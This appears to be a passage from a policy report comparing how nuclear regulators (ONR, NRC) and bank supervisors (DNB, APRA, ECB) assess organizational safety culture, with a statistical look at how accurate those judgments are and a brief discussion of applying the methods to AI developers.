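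Suppose that South is in Britain and wants to save money by merging its mechanical engineering department, which has 40 people, with its electrical engineering department, which has 30. The new department would have 60. The baseline shows that five engineers are qualified to evaluate defective equipment and that two department heads can object to a restart. The merger would leave three such engineers and one head.

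The merger affects two whole departments and several layers of management, so it belongs in Category 2. South can't lower the category by promising to train more engineers, because it must classify the change without counting safeguards.

In its risk assessment, South finds that three engineers would have to do the work of five while distracted by the reorganization, and that a single head would be alone in resisting pressure over the schedule. South therefore decides to train two more engineers before anyone leaves and to keep both heads until after the next refueling shutdown. It will track overtime and overdue evaluations. The ONR thinks such an assessment is often inadequate unless it involves consulting the staff concerned, who know best what their work demands.

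South sends the proposal to the ONR at least 20 working days before the merger is due to start. The ONR can let the merger go ahead or decide to review the proposal, in which case South has to wait for agreement. If the training then falls behind, South should delay the merger.

South might try to avoid this scrutiny by splitting the change into steps, moving four engineers in January, appointing a joint head in March and leaving ten vacancies unfilled over the summer. Each step might pass as Category 3 or 4. The ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look for it in the licensee's register of changes.

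The process would protect the number and competence of South's engineers, but it wouldn't stop a manager from asking one of them whether he can support a restart on Thursday.

### Before a company gets a license

An applicant for a site license may have no reactor to inspect, and its organization may be growing quickly. The ONR wants the applicant's system for controlling organizational change to have been fully working for about 12 months before the licensing decision. Inspectors can then see how the company has handled real changes, instead of relying on an organization chart. The ONR accepts that a new organization may not be "right first time" and will keep changing.

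The applicant's baseline may specify different staffing for each phase of the project, with points at which work must stop until the right people are in place. The ONR also asks the government for assurances about the applicant's finances. A year of evidence is useful, but the applicant hasn't yet had to choose between repairing a reactor and restarting it on time.

### Recording signs of culture

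To see how people behave between reorganizations, inspectors use nine "warning flags," which the ONR derived mainly from studies of major accidents. The ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors*, updated in June 2026, lists them:

- complacency and overconfidence
- compromised decision making
- poor relations with regulators
- deviation from standards
- isolation from the rest of the industry
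- poorly managed change
- missed learning
- inconsistent leadership
- lack of personal ownership and engagement.

Inspectors flag positive and negative signs during their ordinary work, and specialists later look for patterns in the flags. Unlike the NRC's cross-cutting aspects, a flag doesn't have to be attached to a documented failure. Under this system, an inspector at Davis-Besse could have recorded the repeated cleaning of the air coolers under "missed learning," even though the leaks were within limits. The disadvantage is that the ONR has no agreed number of flags at which it must act.

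*Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024) describes a trial by a team of about 20 inspectors responsible for two licensees' sites. They collected around 30 observations a month. After about six months, five inspectors printed the observations on sticky notes, sorted them under the nine flags and looked for recurring themes. They found pockets of good behavior and areas with more warning signs. The ONR used the results to plan its inspections and help decide how much attention the sites needed. The team had recorded nothing under some flags, which made it question whether its inspections were adequate.

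The ONR also carries out dedicated culture inspections, typically after whistleblowing or a worrying trend in incidents, or before it permits an activity. In a second trial, inspectors used the flags to structure one of these inspections and gave the licensee a list of strengths and threats, making clear that the list was not a verdict on its culture. The June 2026 guide likewise tells inspectors not to call a culture good or poor, but to ask managers whether their culture supports safe operation and how they know.

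*Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021) describes an earlier case in which specialist inspectors identified several factors affecting a licensee's safety performance. The inspectors redirected their own work in response, and the licensee used the findings in its improvement plans.

These cases show that inspectors can collect such evidence and that licensees will discuss it. They are weak evidence that the method makes plants safer, because neither author named the sites, Sugden reported no later change in their safety performance, and both authors worked for the ONR.

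The method depends heavily on what individual inspectors notice and choose to write down. When the ONR consulted industry and other regulators on a draft of the guide, some asked whether ONR inspectors had the right skills. Inspectors' own organization may also influence what they notice. *An independent culture assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2023) found that the ONR's culture supported its mission but also posed challenges and threats.

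### Checking a licensee's own assessment

The ONR prefers licensees to assess their own culture and also commission independent assessments. Its inspectors then judge whether the methods were sound. The ONR considers a survey without interviews, observation or other qualitative evidence inadequate in most cases, unless it repeats an earlier survey to track progress. As a rough guide, an experienced assessor may need 16 individual interviews or eight focus groups, and should continue until further sessions reveal nothing new. The assessor shouldn't rely only on participants who volunteer.

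The IAEA requires companies to use "recognized experts" for these assessments. The ONR wants experts but doesn't care whether they are recognized, because people can become known through good marketing.

The ONR accepts a response rate above 30 percent when the licensee surveys its whole workforce, while the NRC looks for at least 60 percent. When the rate is near 30 percent, most of the workforce has not responded, so the interviews need to include some of those people.

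### The Manchester measure

British licensees used different models of culture, which made their results hard to compare. In 2022 the ONR commissioned the University of Manchester's business school to develop a common survey, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI).

*Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* describes how Siegl, Clarke and colleagues developed a safety culture questionnaire. They began with existing research and interviews with ten experts, then interviewed 15 people at eight licensees to help them write the questions. Next, they asked 14 employees and contractors to think aloud while answering. This last group said their answers about leaders would depend on which leaders the question meant, so the researchers separated senior leaders from line managers.

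The team tested 90 questions on 952 people at eight licensees and removed those that didn't distinguish clearly between different parts of culture. A second survey drew 3,480 responses from 15 of the 17 licensees. The final version has 60 questions on six subjects:

- senior leadership
- line management
- immersion (whether staff feel valued and engaged)
- accountability
- challenge
- reporting.

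Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, reported high scores across the industry. On a scale from 1 to 5, challenge averaged 4.4, and accountability had the lowest average of the six, at 3.44. Staff rated line managers 4.28 for acting consistently with what they said about safety, but rated senior leaders only 3.40.

Shaw took the score for challenge as a sign that people in the industry challenge one another a great deal, but the score shows more directly that they believe they do. At the NIST research reactor, staff also gave high scores in a survey but graded the same traits much lower in interviews.

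The researchers tested the measure against employees' ratings of safety performance. Differences in the six scores accounted for 48 percent of the variation in how employees rated their organization and 17 percent of the variation in how they rated themselves. But the same people supplied the scores and the ratings, so a generally contented employee would probably have given high marks for both.

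The other test compared organizations' scores with the opinions of 67 ONR inspectors, who rated the safety performance of the organizations they inspected. Organizations they rated highly scored better on all six subjects than those they rated poorly, but better than those they rated in the middle only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

This is better evidence because the inspectors and the staff judged separately, but it still compares one set of opinions with another. The study left out accident and incident data because serious events are rare and organizations record lesser ones differently. These are sound reasons, but the study therefore did not test whether a low score predicts accidents or equipment failures.

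### The 2025 review and the changes since

The ONR launched the NISCI in June 2025. Recommendation 38 of the government's later Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review calls on boards to assess and actively manage safety culture, and names the NISCI as a way to do so. According to the ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026), more than half of Britain's licensed sites had adopted it within a year.

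Its use remains voluntary, though inspectors may encourage a licensee to use it. The ONR sets no target scores. It made only minor changes when it reissued its guides to license condition 36 and the warning flags in 2026, so inspectors apply them much as before.

Recommendation 38 makes it harder for a board to leave culture to the safety department, but it may also make the survey less reliable. In the Manchester study, each organization learned how it ranked against the others, and a board that is accountable for its culture will want to rank well. Managers may then press staff to give better scores, which staff can do without changing how they work.

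## How bank supervisors examine behavior and culture

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), relies heavily on interviews when it examines the culture of banks, insurers and pension funds, and its staff also sit in on board meetings. Managers have less control over what a director says in an interview or does in a three-hour meeting than over survey scores.

Banks resemble frontier AI developers more closely than nuclear plants do. Most bank employees work in offices, and banks compete hard for customers and can launch a product or reorganize a department within months. Supervisors often use the term "risk culture" for how a bank's people notice, discuss and act on risks.

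### Why supervisors began after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked a bank's figures and controls, including whether it had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book by the Dutch central bank (DNB) for other supervisors, explains why DNB's staff came to think these checks were not enough. They blamed the crisis more on how directors behaved within banks' formal structures than on the structures themselves.

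The Libor scandal strengthened the case for examining behavior and culture at banks. Employees at several banks had manipulated an interest rate that lenders worldwide used at the time to price mortgages and other products. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, was fined €774 million and blamed a few dishonest employees. Staff at DNB, the Dutch central bank, thought that removing those employees did not settle whether the bank's leaders, strategy or incentives had encouraged them.

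Dutch law requires a bank to organize itself so that its operations are controlled and sound. European guidelines add that the directors who oversee a bank's executives must be ready and able to challenge them. DNB, the Dutch central bank, reasoned that it could not check this from an organization chart. These rules give DNB a stronger legal basis than the NRC, whose policy on culture is only an expectation, although the law does not define a sound culture.

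DNB began this work in 2010. It recruited four organizational psychologists, two change-management specialists and two lawyers with banking experience, according to *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an independent study based on interviews with 25 people. Some DNB staff were skeptical at first and asked whether the new team was doing the work of consultants.

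### The Dutch method, step by step

DNB's model of culture is an iceberg with three layers, much like Schein's. Behavior is visible, group dynamics lie just below the surface, and beliefs lie deepest. To get below the surface, the team usually traces one important decision. Suppose that a bank has bought a smaller lender and that the purchase is going badly. An examination would follow these steps:

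1. **Choose the firm or theme.** DNB usually picks firms whose conduct worries it. It also examines one theme at several firms at once, such as decision-making in 2011 and the capacity for change in 2014.
2. **Read the documents.** The team studies the firm's business and governance, forms a hypothesis and selects a decision, here the purchase. It explains its plans to the management board in person, then reads the minutes and analyses behind the decision.
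3. **Collect written answers.** Directors assess their own leadership, communication and decision-making. The team can also survey employees, for example on whether managers act according to the firm's stated values.
4. **Interview.** The team asks directors and senior staff what they did about the purchase, why they did it and how they understood their colleagues' behavior.
5. **Observe the board.** Two supervisors attend a meeting. They note who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and how much room there is for dissent.
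6. **Analyze.** Each interviewer first sorts the findings alone. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods reveal it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then challenge the conclusions, and do so again once the team has made its final assessment.
7. **Tell the board.** The team prefers a face-to-face discussion to a letter, because it wants directors to recognize the problem and take responsibility for it.
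8. **Follow up.** DNB monitors whether the firm's behavior changes and whether the change lasts.

In this example, the minutes might record that the board approved the purchase unanimously. In interviews, two directors might say they had doubts but kept them to themselves. At the meeting, the chief executive might speak first and longest. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that directors don't voice doubts in front of the chief executive.

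The team also listens for words that people repeat. On one board, directors kept mentioning "respect", so the team asked each of them what they meant by it. The team concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticize one another plainly. Other boards found self-examination difficult. In their self-assessments, some directors referred to their CVs or wrote that they did not understand the questions.

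DNB says it sets minimum requirements and does not prescribe an ideal culture. But unlike the ONR, which avoids verdicts, it gives each assessment a color. Green means the firm needs no intervention for now. Orange means the firm has serious risks that usually haven't yet caused major financial problems, and DNB tries to persuade the board to deal with them. Red means the board can't question its own beliefs and doesn't recognize that its behavior is risky, so DNB applies pressure to get quick changes. Disagreeing with a finding is therefore risky for a board, because directors who reject it for good reasons may look much like directors in denial.

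By 2015 the team had completed more than 50 assessments and found serious problems at more than half of the boards it had examined. DNB mostly examined firms that already worried it, so this result is weak evidence about boards in general. Typical problems were a dominant chief executive, docile colleagues and informal decisions that bypassed the official process.

DNB keeps its reports confidential and publishes only anonymous examples. Conley and colleagues heard about one case in which the team identified a dysfunctional chief executive and persuaded him to leave. He later thanked DNB, because he had known he was wrong for the job but had not found a graceful way out. In another case, a board member reacted angrily to the team's report, but two years later the firm had made the proposed changes. A third firm changed little and remained resentful.

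### Australia's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

A much fuller public account exists for Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution. It had sold customers unsuitable products, charged fees for advice it did not give, and used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. In 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over breaches of money-laundering law. That August, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

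The three members of the panel reported the following April. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, drew on several kinds of evidence:

- a 61-question survey, sent to nearly 10,000 staff in the bank's upper layers, which about 6,000 answered
- more than 90 interviews with current and former directors and staff
- 11 further interviews about how members of the executive committee worked together
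- 11 focus groups with about 110 managers, whom the inquiry team chose at random
- more than 10,000 documents, including minutes, audit reports and emails.

The panel's main conclusion was that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". The bank managed its lending and other financial risks well, but neglected the risks of breaking rules, mistreating customers and running faulty processes. The panel identified four cultural traits behind this:

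- **Complacency.** The bank ranked first on many financial measures, so its people assumed that it was well run. They readily tolerated late projects and delays in fixing problems that auditors had found.
- **Reacting late.** Problems tended to get attention only once they were obvious or had begun to harm the bank's reputation.
- **Insularity.** The bank did not learn enough from its own mistakes or from those of others.
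- **Collegiality.** Colleagues trusted one another and sought consensus, which slowed decisions and discouraged criticism. They also excused bad results too readily when someone had meant well.

The first of these traits was also present at Davis-Besse, where good ratings had reassured both the owner and the NRC. The panel contrasted the bank's "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that supports safety in other industries. Its finding about collegiality is more surprising, because the nuclear industry's lists of healthy traits include trust and respect. An assessor using such a list might have counted them in the bank's favor without asking whether anyone checked that the trust was deserved.

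The panel made 35 recommendations, including a senior committee for non-financial risks, better reporting of customer complaints to the board, and pay cuts for executives when risks were badly managed. It also wanted leaders to ask whether they should treat a customer a certain way, not only whether the law allowed it.

Like most accident investigators, the panel started from known failures and looked for their causes. It also had close ties to the regulator, APRA. Panel member John Laker had chaired APRA until 2014, APRA's staff did much of the fieldwork alongside the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, and the panel's terms of reference covered the bank's conduct but not APRA's. The variety of evidence makes the findings about the bank more credible, but the panel was poorly placed to judge whether APRA should have acted sooner.

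### A billion dollars of extra capital

APRA (2018) raised Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion and accepted its legally enforceable undertaking to act on the report. The increase would stay until APRA was satisfied that the bank had dealt with the recommendations. Under the terms Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced, the bank had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that named the executives responsible for each action. An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months.

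APRA halved the extra requirement in November 2020 in response to the bank's progress (APRA, 2020). Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had finished its plan in September and that the reviewer's thirteenth report had followed. APRA then checked for itself that the changes would last. It removed the remaining A$500 million on September 30, 2022, more than four years after imposing the requirement (APRA, 2022).

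Unlike a fine, extra capital still belongs to the bank, but shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than borrowed money. If the difference is six percentage points a year, an extra A$1 billion costs about A$60 million annually. The burden was modest for a bank of this size. According to Commonwealth Bank (2022), the release of the last A$500 million raised its main capital ratio by only 0.15 percentage points. The advantage over a fine is that the cost continues until the bank has fixed the problem.

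APRA also asked Australia's largest financial institutions to assess themselves against the report and have their boards endorse the results. This was much cheaper than an inquiry at each firm, but it relied on boards to recognize their own complacency. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* groups such self-assessments with industry-wide staff surveys as ways to examine culture from a distance, in contrast to the Dutch visits. Firms are easier to compare when they all use the same survey, but supervisors are more likely to learn why a firm scored badly by visiting it.

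APRA has since used extra capital requirements in a similar way at Westpac, another large bank, which it investigated in 2020. APRA (2025) announced that it would remove the last A$500 million of this requirement after Westpac completed a multi-year program to change how it managed risk.

### The European Central Bank drops its draft guide

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In its draft *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the ECB judged that banks had generally not made enough progress, and it promised closer scrutiny. The guide was to set out both what the ECB expected of banks and which practices it had seen work well.

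The ECB received more than 1,000 comments and never adopted the guide. On June 26, 2026, the ECB (2026) said it would instead publish a report in the first quarter of 2027 that covers only good practices. It made this decision as part of a review of about 130 supervisory publications and discontinued around 40 of them.

Frank Elderson, who wrote the foreword to the Dutch book in 2015 and is now vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, denied that the ECB was lowering its standards. He explained in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026) that the guides had never been legally binding and that supervisors should not react merely because a bank departs from one. They should instead explain what risk they see and how it relates to the law. A bank may comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices.

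Banks' legal duties therefore stay the same, and ECB supervisors can still examine risk culture. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance remain, although it is revising them. But ECB supervisors will not get the draft guide's more detailed expectations. A supervisor who thinks a board suppresses dissent will have to show why this is dangerous at that particular bank. This is harder than citing a guide, but it should produce better-argued findings.

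### What is known about the effects

Most of the evidence about this work comes from supervisors' and firms' own accounts. DNB reported in 2015 that outside directors were holding executives to account more often, that boards were consulting risk staff earlier, and that some board members had lost their jobs. A consulting firm evaluated the program by interviewing directors at nine institutions, as well as experts and officials, and found mostly positive reactions, but these don't show whether the banks became safer.

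DNB (2023) later reviewed its examinations of 19 banks since 2015. It judged that much had improved but that directors still spent too little time reflecting on how they worked. This is the supervisor's opinion of its own field. DNB also chose most of these banks because of specific concerns, so differences between the earlier and later groups may reflect which banks it examined.

The people Conley and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the program's effects. One adviser had seen the culture of several banks change, while another saw no evidence that the program worked. The researchers did not set out to measure its effectiveness and concluded that its tangible effect remained unproven. Their interviewees were volunteers, and several bankers declined to take part, perhaps because of bad experiences.

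The Australian record is more concrete, but it mainly shows that Commonwealth Bank carried out its plan and that APRA expected the changes to last. Showing that the changes reduced harm would require comparing the bank's later losses, rule breaches and customer complaints with those of similar banks. Even that comparison could mislead, because a bank that enters such a program after an unusually bad period would probably improve somewhat anyway. DNB could avoid this problem in its thematic reviews by drawing lots to decide which firms to examine first, then comparing those firms with the ones still waiting.

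### Three objections from bankers

Some bankers doubted that DNB's staff were qualified to judge them. One interviewee said older directors disliked being watched by a 32-year-old, and another banker worried that the program was becoming a hobby for psychologists. Others valued the psychologists because they noticed things that financial specialists missed. DNB partly addresses the doubts about expertise by working with the supervisors who already know each firm. Experienced former bankers on the team would help more, provided they did not share the directors' assumptions.

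Culture findings are also hard to contest. No Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive, and a consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB avoids defining a good culture partly because banks would then ask what legal authority it had. Many bankers believed a poor culture report could affect their "fit and proper" test, which DNB uses to decide whether a person may serve as a director. DNB's staff said the two were not directly connected, though some conceded that concerns might reach the colleagues who supervise the bank day to day. One lawyer thought fear of failing the test explained most of the program's success.

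If the lawyer is right, much of the program's force comes from a sanction that DNB says it does not apply. It would be fairer to tell directors when a culture finding can count against them and to let them respond before it does. Findings about specific conduct are also easier to dispute than findings about culture. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, said in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he was careful not to focus too much on culture, because behavior ultimately matters most.

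The third complaint was that boards perform for their observers. One chief executive interrupted a meeting to tell colleagues that they were "acting weird". His board settled its disagreements beforehand, in case the supervisors mistook them for dysfunction. Other bankers said that directors forgot about the observers within minutes and that a chief executive could not hide a domineering manner for long. DNB observes a board late in the process, mainly to check what it has already learned. That is sensible, but a board that hides its disagreements could still mislead the team, so supervisors also need to compare what they see with older minutes, as the NRC's assessors can.

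Several interviewees also thought DNB focused too much on the top of the organization, when middle managers do more to change a bank's culture.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Of bank supervisors' methods, tracing a single decision would transfer best to AI developers, because it doesn't require elaborate tools or a settled theory of good culture. A supervisor could ask who knew about a worrying test result before a developer released a model, who objected, and what happened next. Other methods depend on powers or records that a new AI regulator might lack.

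| Banking practice | What it depends on | Prospects at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing one decision | Access to documents and the people involved | Good, if the regulator can compel access |
| Observing the board | Important decisions being made in board meetings | Uncertain, because research teams may settle technical questions earlier |
| Challenge by other supervisors | Colleagues who have examined similar firms | Weak at first, but better with experience |
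| Extra capital | An existing capital requirement | Poor; a regulator would need another temporary burden |
| Testing directors' suitability | A law that lets the regulator reject them | Poor without new legislation |
| Checking findings against results | Long records of losses, breaches and complaints | Poor for severe harms, which have little history |

Bank supervisors also had the power to examine banks before they turned to culture. DNB could send psychologists into a boardroom because banks already had to admit its staff and answer their questions. An AI regulator that relied on voluntary access would probably see the most confident developers first, and could lose that access after a critical report.

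Timing would also be a problem. The Australian panel needed about six months to examine Commonwealth Bank, which then took more than three years to complete its remedial plan. In that time, an AI developer might release several generations of models and replace many of the managers whose decisions a panel had studied.

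## How accurate regulators' judgments of culture have been

Bank supervisors can't yet show that the boards they criticized were the ones that would later get into trouble. The NRC is better placed to check its judgments, because its inspectors have recorded the likely causes of small failures at every American plant since 2006, and the agency knows what happened at each plant afterward. NRC staff reviewed parts of this record in 2014, 2020 and 2023.

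In the NRC's on-site assessments, reliability means that different assessors agree. Validity here means that plants judged weak later perform worse than others. A judgment can be reliable and valid but still useless if it comes too late for anyone to act on it.

### The 2023 figures

The NRC's 2023 review covered the years 2007 to 2021. Its leader also managed the agency's safety culture program, so she was partly assessing her own work. The reviewers took plants in Column 1 of the Action Matrix, where the NRC does only routine inspections, and asked whether those with many signs of weak culture in one year had more trouble in the next. The signs included cross-cutting aspects and complaints from workers. The reviewers counted three kinds of trouble:

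- a move out of Column 1 to closer oversight
- a "precursor", meaning a White finding in reactor safety or an event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the core
- a reactive inspection, which the NRC may launch after an event.

The link was strongest between cross-cutting aspects and moves to closer oversight. The table's last column is the risk ratio, the percentage for plants at or above the cutoff divided by the percentage for the rest.

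| Findings in one year | Moved the next year, at or above the cutoff | Moved the next year, below it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more with a human performance aspect | 42.4% | 17.5% | 2.4 |
| 6 or more with a problem resolution aspect | 43.2% | 17.0% | 2.5 |

A plant above either cutoff was therefore about two and a half times as likely to decline as other plants. But nearly 58 percent of plants with many human performance aspects and nearly 57 percent of those with many problem resolution aspects stayed in Column 1.

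The cutoffs picked out roughly the worst tenth of plants. Suppose that the NRC has 1,000 yearly records from Column 1 plants and that exactly 100 of them are above the human performance cutoff. The review's percentages then give these numbers:

| Human performance findings | Moved to closer oversight | Stayed in Column 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Fewer than 14 | 158 | 742 | 900 |
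| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The count is a reasonable way to decide which plants to inspect but a poor basis for a penalty. If the NRC fined all 100 plants above the cutoff, it would fine 58 that were not about to decline and miss 158 that were. If it inspected those 100 plants instead, 42 of them would be about to decline, compared with about 20 if it had chosen 100 plants at random.

In 2025, the NRC's staff cited this result in a paper to the commissioners that proposed changes to the whole oversight process. They described the result as applying to plants that had reached the thresholds for a cross-cutting theme, but the reviewers had used lower cutoffs. A plant with 15 human performance findings was in the riskier group, but under the rules in force since 2015 it could easily have had no cross-cutting theme.

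### Why the 2014 review found no link

The NRC's *Working Group Recommendations to Revise the Substantive Cross-Cutting Issue Process*, from December 2014, reports that a staff review found no correlation between "substantive cross-cutting issues" and plants' performance. Plants had moved to closer oversight 86 times without the NRC having raised such an issue, and it had even recorded a theme in only ten of those cases. The staff concluded that these issues were not a leading indicator of decline and that the process cost a lot for no apparent gain in safety.

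The hypothetical table shows how both results can be true. Plants with many findings are at much greater risk, but 158 of the 200 declines happen at plants with fewer findings because there are so many more of those plants. Someone who looks back from the declines will therefore usually find no warning, even though warnings do indicate a higher risk of decline.

The two reviews also tested different measures. The 2023 reviewers used the number of findings across a whole area, while the other review used substantive issues. A substantive issue depended on just four related findings, which could occur by chance, and on the regional office's discretion. Chance and discretion could both weaken a signal that was present in the raw count.

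A correct warning can look mistaken if it prompts a plant to fix its problems. For example, if 42 percent of the plants that received an issue would have declined without it, and the issue prompted half of those plants to fix their problems, only 21 percent would decline. That is hardly more than the 17.5 percent among other plants. A reviewer would see almost no correlation between issues and later decline, even though the process had prevented half of the declines. In 2014 the staff wrote that they could not say definitively that the process was "either effective or ineffective", because nobody could prove that a licensee's response had prevented something worse.

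### What else could explain the 2023 figures

Most Green findings received an aspect, so plants with many aspects generally have many findings. The 2023 reviewers did not compare the number of aspects with the number of findings. Counting failures without trying to identify their causes might have predicted decline just as well. If so, the figures show that plants with many small failures tend to have larger ones, but provide little evidence about culture.

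Both sides of the comparison also came from the same inspectors, who wrote the Green findings in one year and many of the White findings in the next. A demanding team, or one that had come to distrust a plant, would tend to produce more of both. A plant can also move out of Column 1 because of the statistics it reports to the NRC, which inspectors have less influence over. Counting only those moves would have been a fairer test.

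The reviewers found a hint of this problem in their own data. Reactive inspections were most closely associated with plants that had a moderately high number of warning signs, not the highest number. When the risk from an event is near the borderline, NRC managers can decide whether to send a team, and their criteria include concerns about how the licensee runs the plant. The reviewers thought that awareness of a weak culture might be influencing this decision. If so, the inspection doesn't confirm the earlier judgment of the plant's culture, because that judgment partly led to the inspection.

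Changes over time also make the figures harder to interpret. According to the 2014 working group, the average site received about 7.9 human performance aspects and 3.6 problem resolution aspects a year between 2009 and 2013. By 2020 Green findings were down almost 75 percent from 2015, mostly because the NRC had changed its screening. The pandemic had also kept inspectors away, and three of the four regional offices did not complete their routine inspections. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* puts the national total for that year at about 248, or roughly four per site. Its *Calendar Year 2021 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* puts the 2021 total only slightly higher, at about 289.

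Plants with 14 human performance findings therefore come mostly from the earlier years, which alone could create part of the link between findings and decline. Suppose that before 2015 a quarter of all plants declined each year, whatever their culture, and that afterward a tenth did. If every plant above the cutoff came from the earlier period, and the others were split evenly between the two, then 25 percent of the first group would decline and 17.5 percent of the second. The risk ratio would be 1.4 even though the findings predicted nothing. The real ratio is well above that, so a change over time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the published percentages combine all the years, so they can't be used to check whether the link held after the number of findings fell. The average site now has four findings of any kind, so a cutoff of 14 is of little use.

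### Judgments at plants already in trouble

At plants in Column 3, NRC inspectors decide whether to trust the licensee's own account of its cultural weaknesses. The 2023 review includes four cases in which they trusted it, and that trust was justified in two of them.

The two plants that inspectors misjudged already had substantive cross-cutting issues when they entered Column 3 in 2008. Inspectors reviewed the companies' analyses, concluded that the companies had identified the relevant weaknesses, and chose not to evaluate the culture themselves. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010. By 2011 one had fallen to Column 4, and the other was under the special process for reactors shut down because of serious problems.

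The other two plants entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012 with no earlier signs of a persistently weak culture. The inspectors again accepted the companies' analyses, and neither plant went beyond Column 2 in the following ten years. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that when a plant's problems have repeatedly had the same causes, the company should have to do more to persuade the regulator that it understands those problems.

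The full assessments at Column 4 plants have a better record. Between 2006 and the 2023 review, only five plants had one: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. Each assessment found several weak traits, and none of the five plants later returned to Column 3 or 4. The reviewers called this part of the program "highly effective".

Five cases can't support such a strong conclusion. If each plant had a one-in-three chance of relapsing, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that none of the five would relapse. Fort Calhoun closed in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019, so those two had little time to relapse. If only the other three are counted, the chance of seeing no relapses rises to about 30 percent.

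Relapses were common elsewhere. An NRC working group reported in February 2014 that since 2000 there had been 37 occasions on which a plant returned to a lower column and then moved back up within a year. One plant did this five times in six years. However, this comparison makes the full assessments look more effective than it should, because the 37 include plants that went no further than Column 2. The working group also pointed to a different cause, which was that the NRC could end its extra oversight in Columns 2 and 3 when a licensee had only planned its repairs, whereas in Column 4 it checked that they had worked. That check may have done more to prevent relapses than anything the culture assessors found. Column 4 plants also went through intensive inspections of their equipment and management alongside the culture assessments.

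The assessments also don't show that assessors can recognize a bad culture, because they knew each of the five plants was failing before they arrived. A proper test would send the same teams to both failing and well-run plants without telling them which were which. This would be hard to arrange because the NRC publishes each plant's Action Matrix column on its website, but assessors from another country might be able to judge written evidence with the plants' names and ratings removed.

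### Evidence from surveys

Surveys avoid one weakness of the NRC's figures, because workers provide the evidence about culture while someone else records the plant's performance. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared sites' scores on an INPO survey with performance measures from INPO and the NRC. INPO had given the survey to nearly 3,000 people at 63 sites, almost every nuclear site in the country. Sites with better scores tended to perform better in the same period, but the correlations were modest and the evidence about later performance was weaker. The study was independent of the inspection program, but its researchers came from the NRC and INPO, which oversee the industry.

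A modest correlation between culture and performance is of limited use to a regulator. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 before chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. A correlation of 0.3 would pass that test, but the survey scores would account for only 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in performance. A regulator could learn something about the industry as a whole from such a result, but it couldn't confidently tell a particular plant that it was in danger.

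It is also unclear whether a poor culture causes safety problems or safety problems lower culture scores. A plant that has just had an embarrassing shutdown may get lower scores because its staff are demoralized. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined many workplace studies and found that injuries predicted a poor safety climate better than a poor climate predicted injuries. Climate also predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Workers' belief that managers were committed to safety was the most dependable predictor of injuries.

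Those studies mostly concern falls, burns and similar injuries, which happen often enough for researchers to count them. Nuclear regulators care most about core damage, which almost never happens. A plant that is careful about hard hats can still neglect its valves, so the injury evidence supports the general idea that culture matters but doesn't show that anyone can use culture to predict a reactor accident.

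### Whether two assessors would agree

Much less is known about reliability, since a steady share of findings with an aspect doesn't show that different inspectors would choose the same aspect for the same finding. The share dipped noticeably in 2013, when the NRC moved to the common language, which suggests that inspectors' choices depended partly on the labels available. People who spoke to the 2014 working group complained that inspectors of radiation protection and emergency planning paid too little attention to cross-cutting causes.

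Small disagreements can change a count greatly. Suppose six failures at a plant have the same cause, and inspectors identify it correctly three times out of four. They will assign the right aspect to all six findings only about 18 percent of the time, so inspectors using a threshold of six will usually miss the pattern.

Inspectors should agree more often when they sort findings into broad areas, but some of that agreement would be due to chance. From 2009 to 2013, an average of about 69 percent of aspects belonged to human performance and 31 percent to problem resolution. Two inspectors who assigned findings at random in those proportions would agree 57 percent of the time. If real inspectors agreed on 80 percent of findings, they would be only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Tests of inspectors should therefore report how far their agreement exceeds chance as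 well as how often they agree.

Full assessments involve more evidence and discussion, so assessors may agree more. At Grand Gulf, which entered Column 3 in 2020, the company had analyzed its own failures and hired outsiders to assess its culture. NRC inspectors read both analyses and did not reject them, so the teams agreed about much. But the inspectors added several weaknesses that they thought the company should have considered, including its failure to learn from events elsewhere and gaps in training. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if each team had worked alone, because the inspectors had read the outsiders' conclusions before reaching their own.

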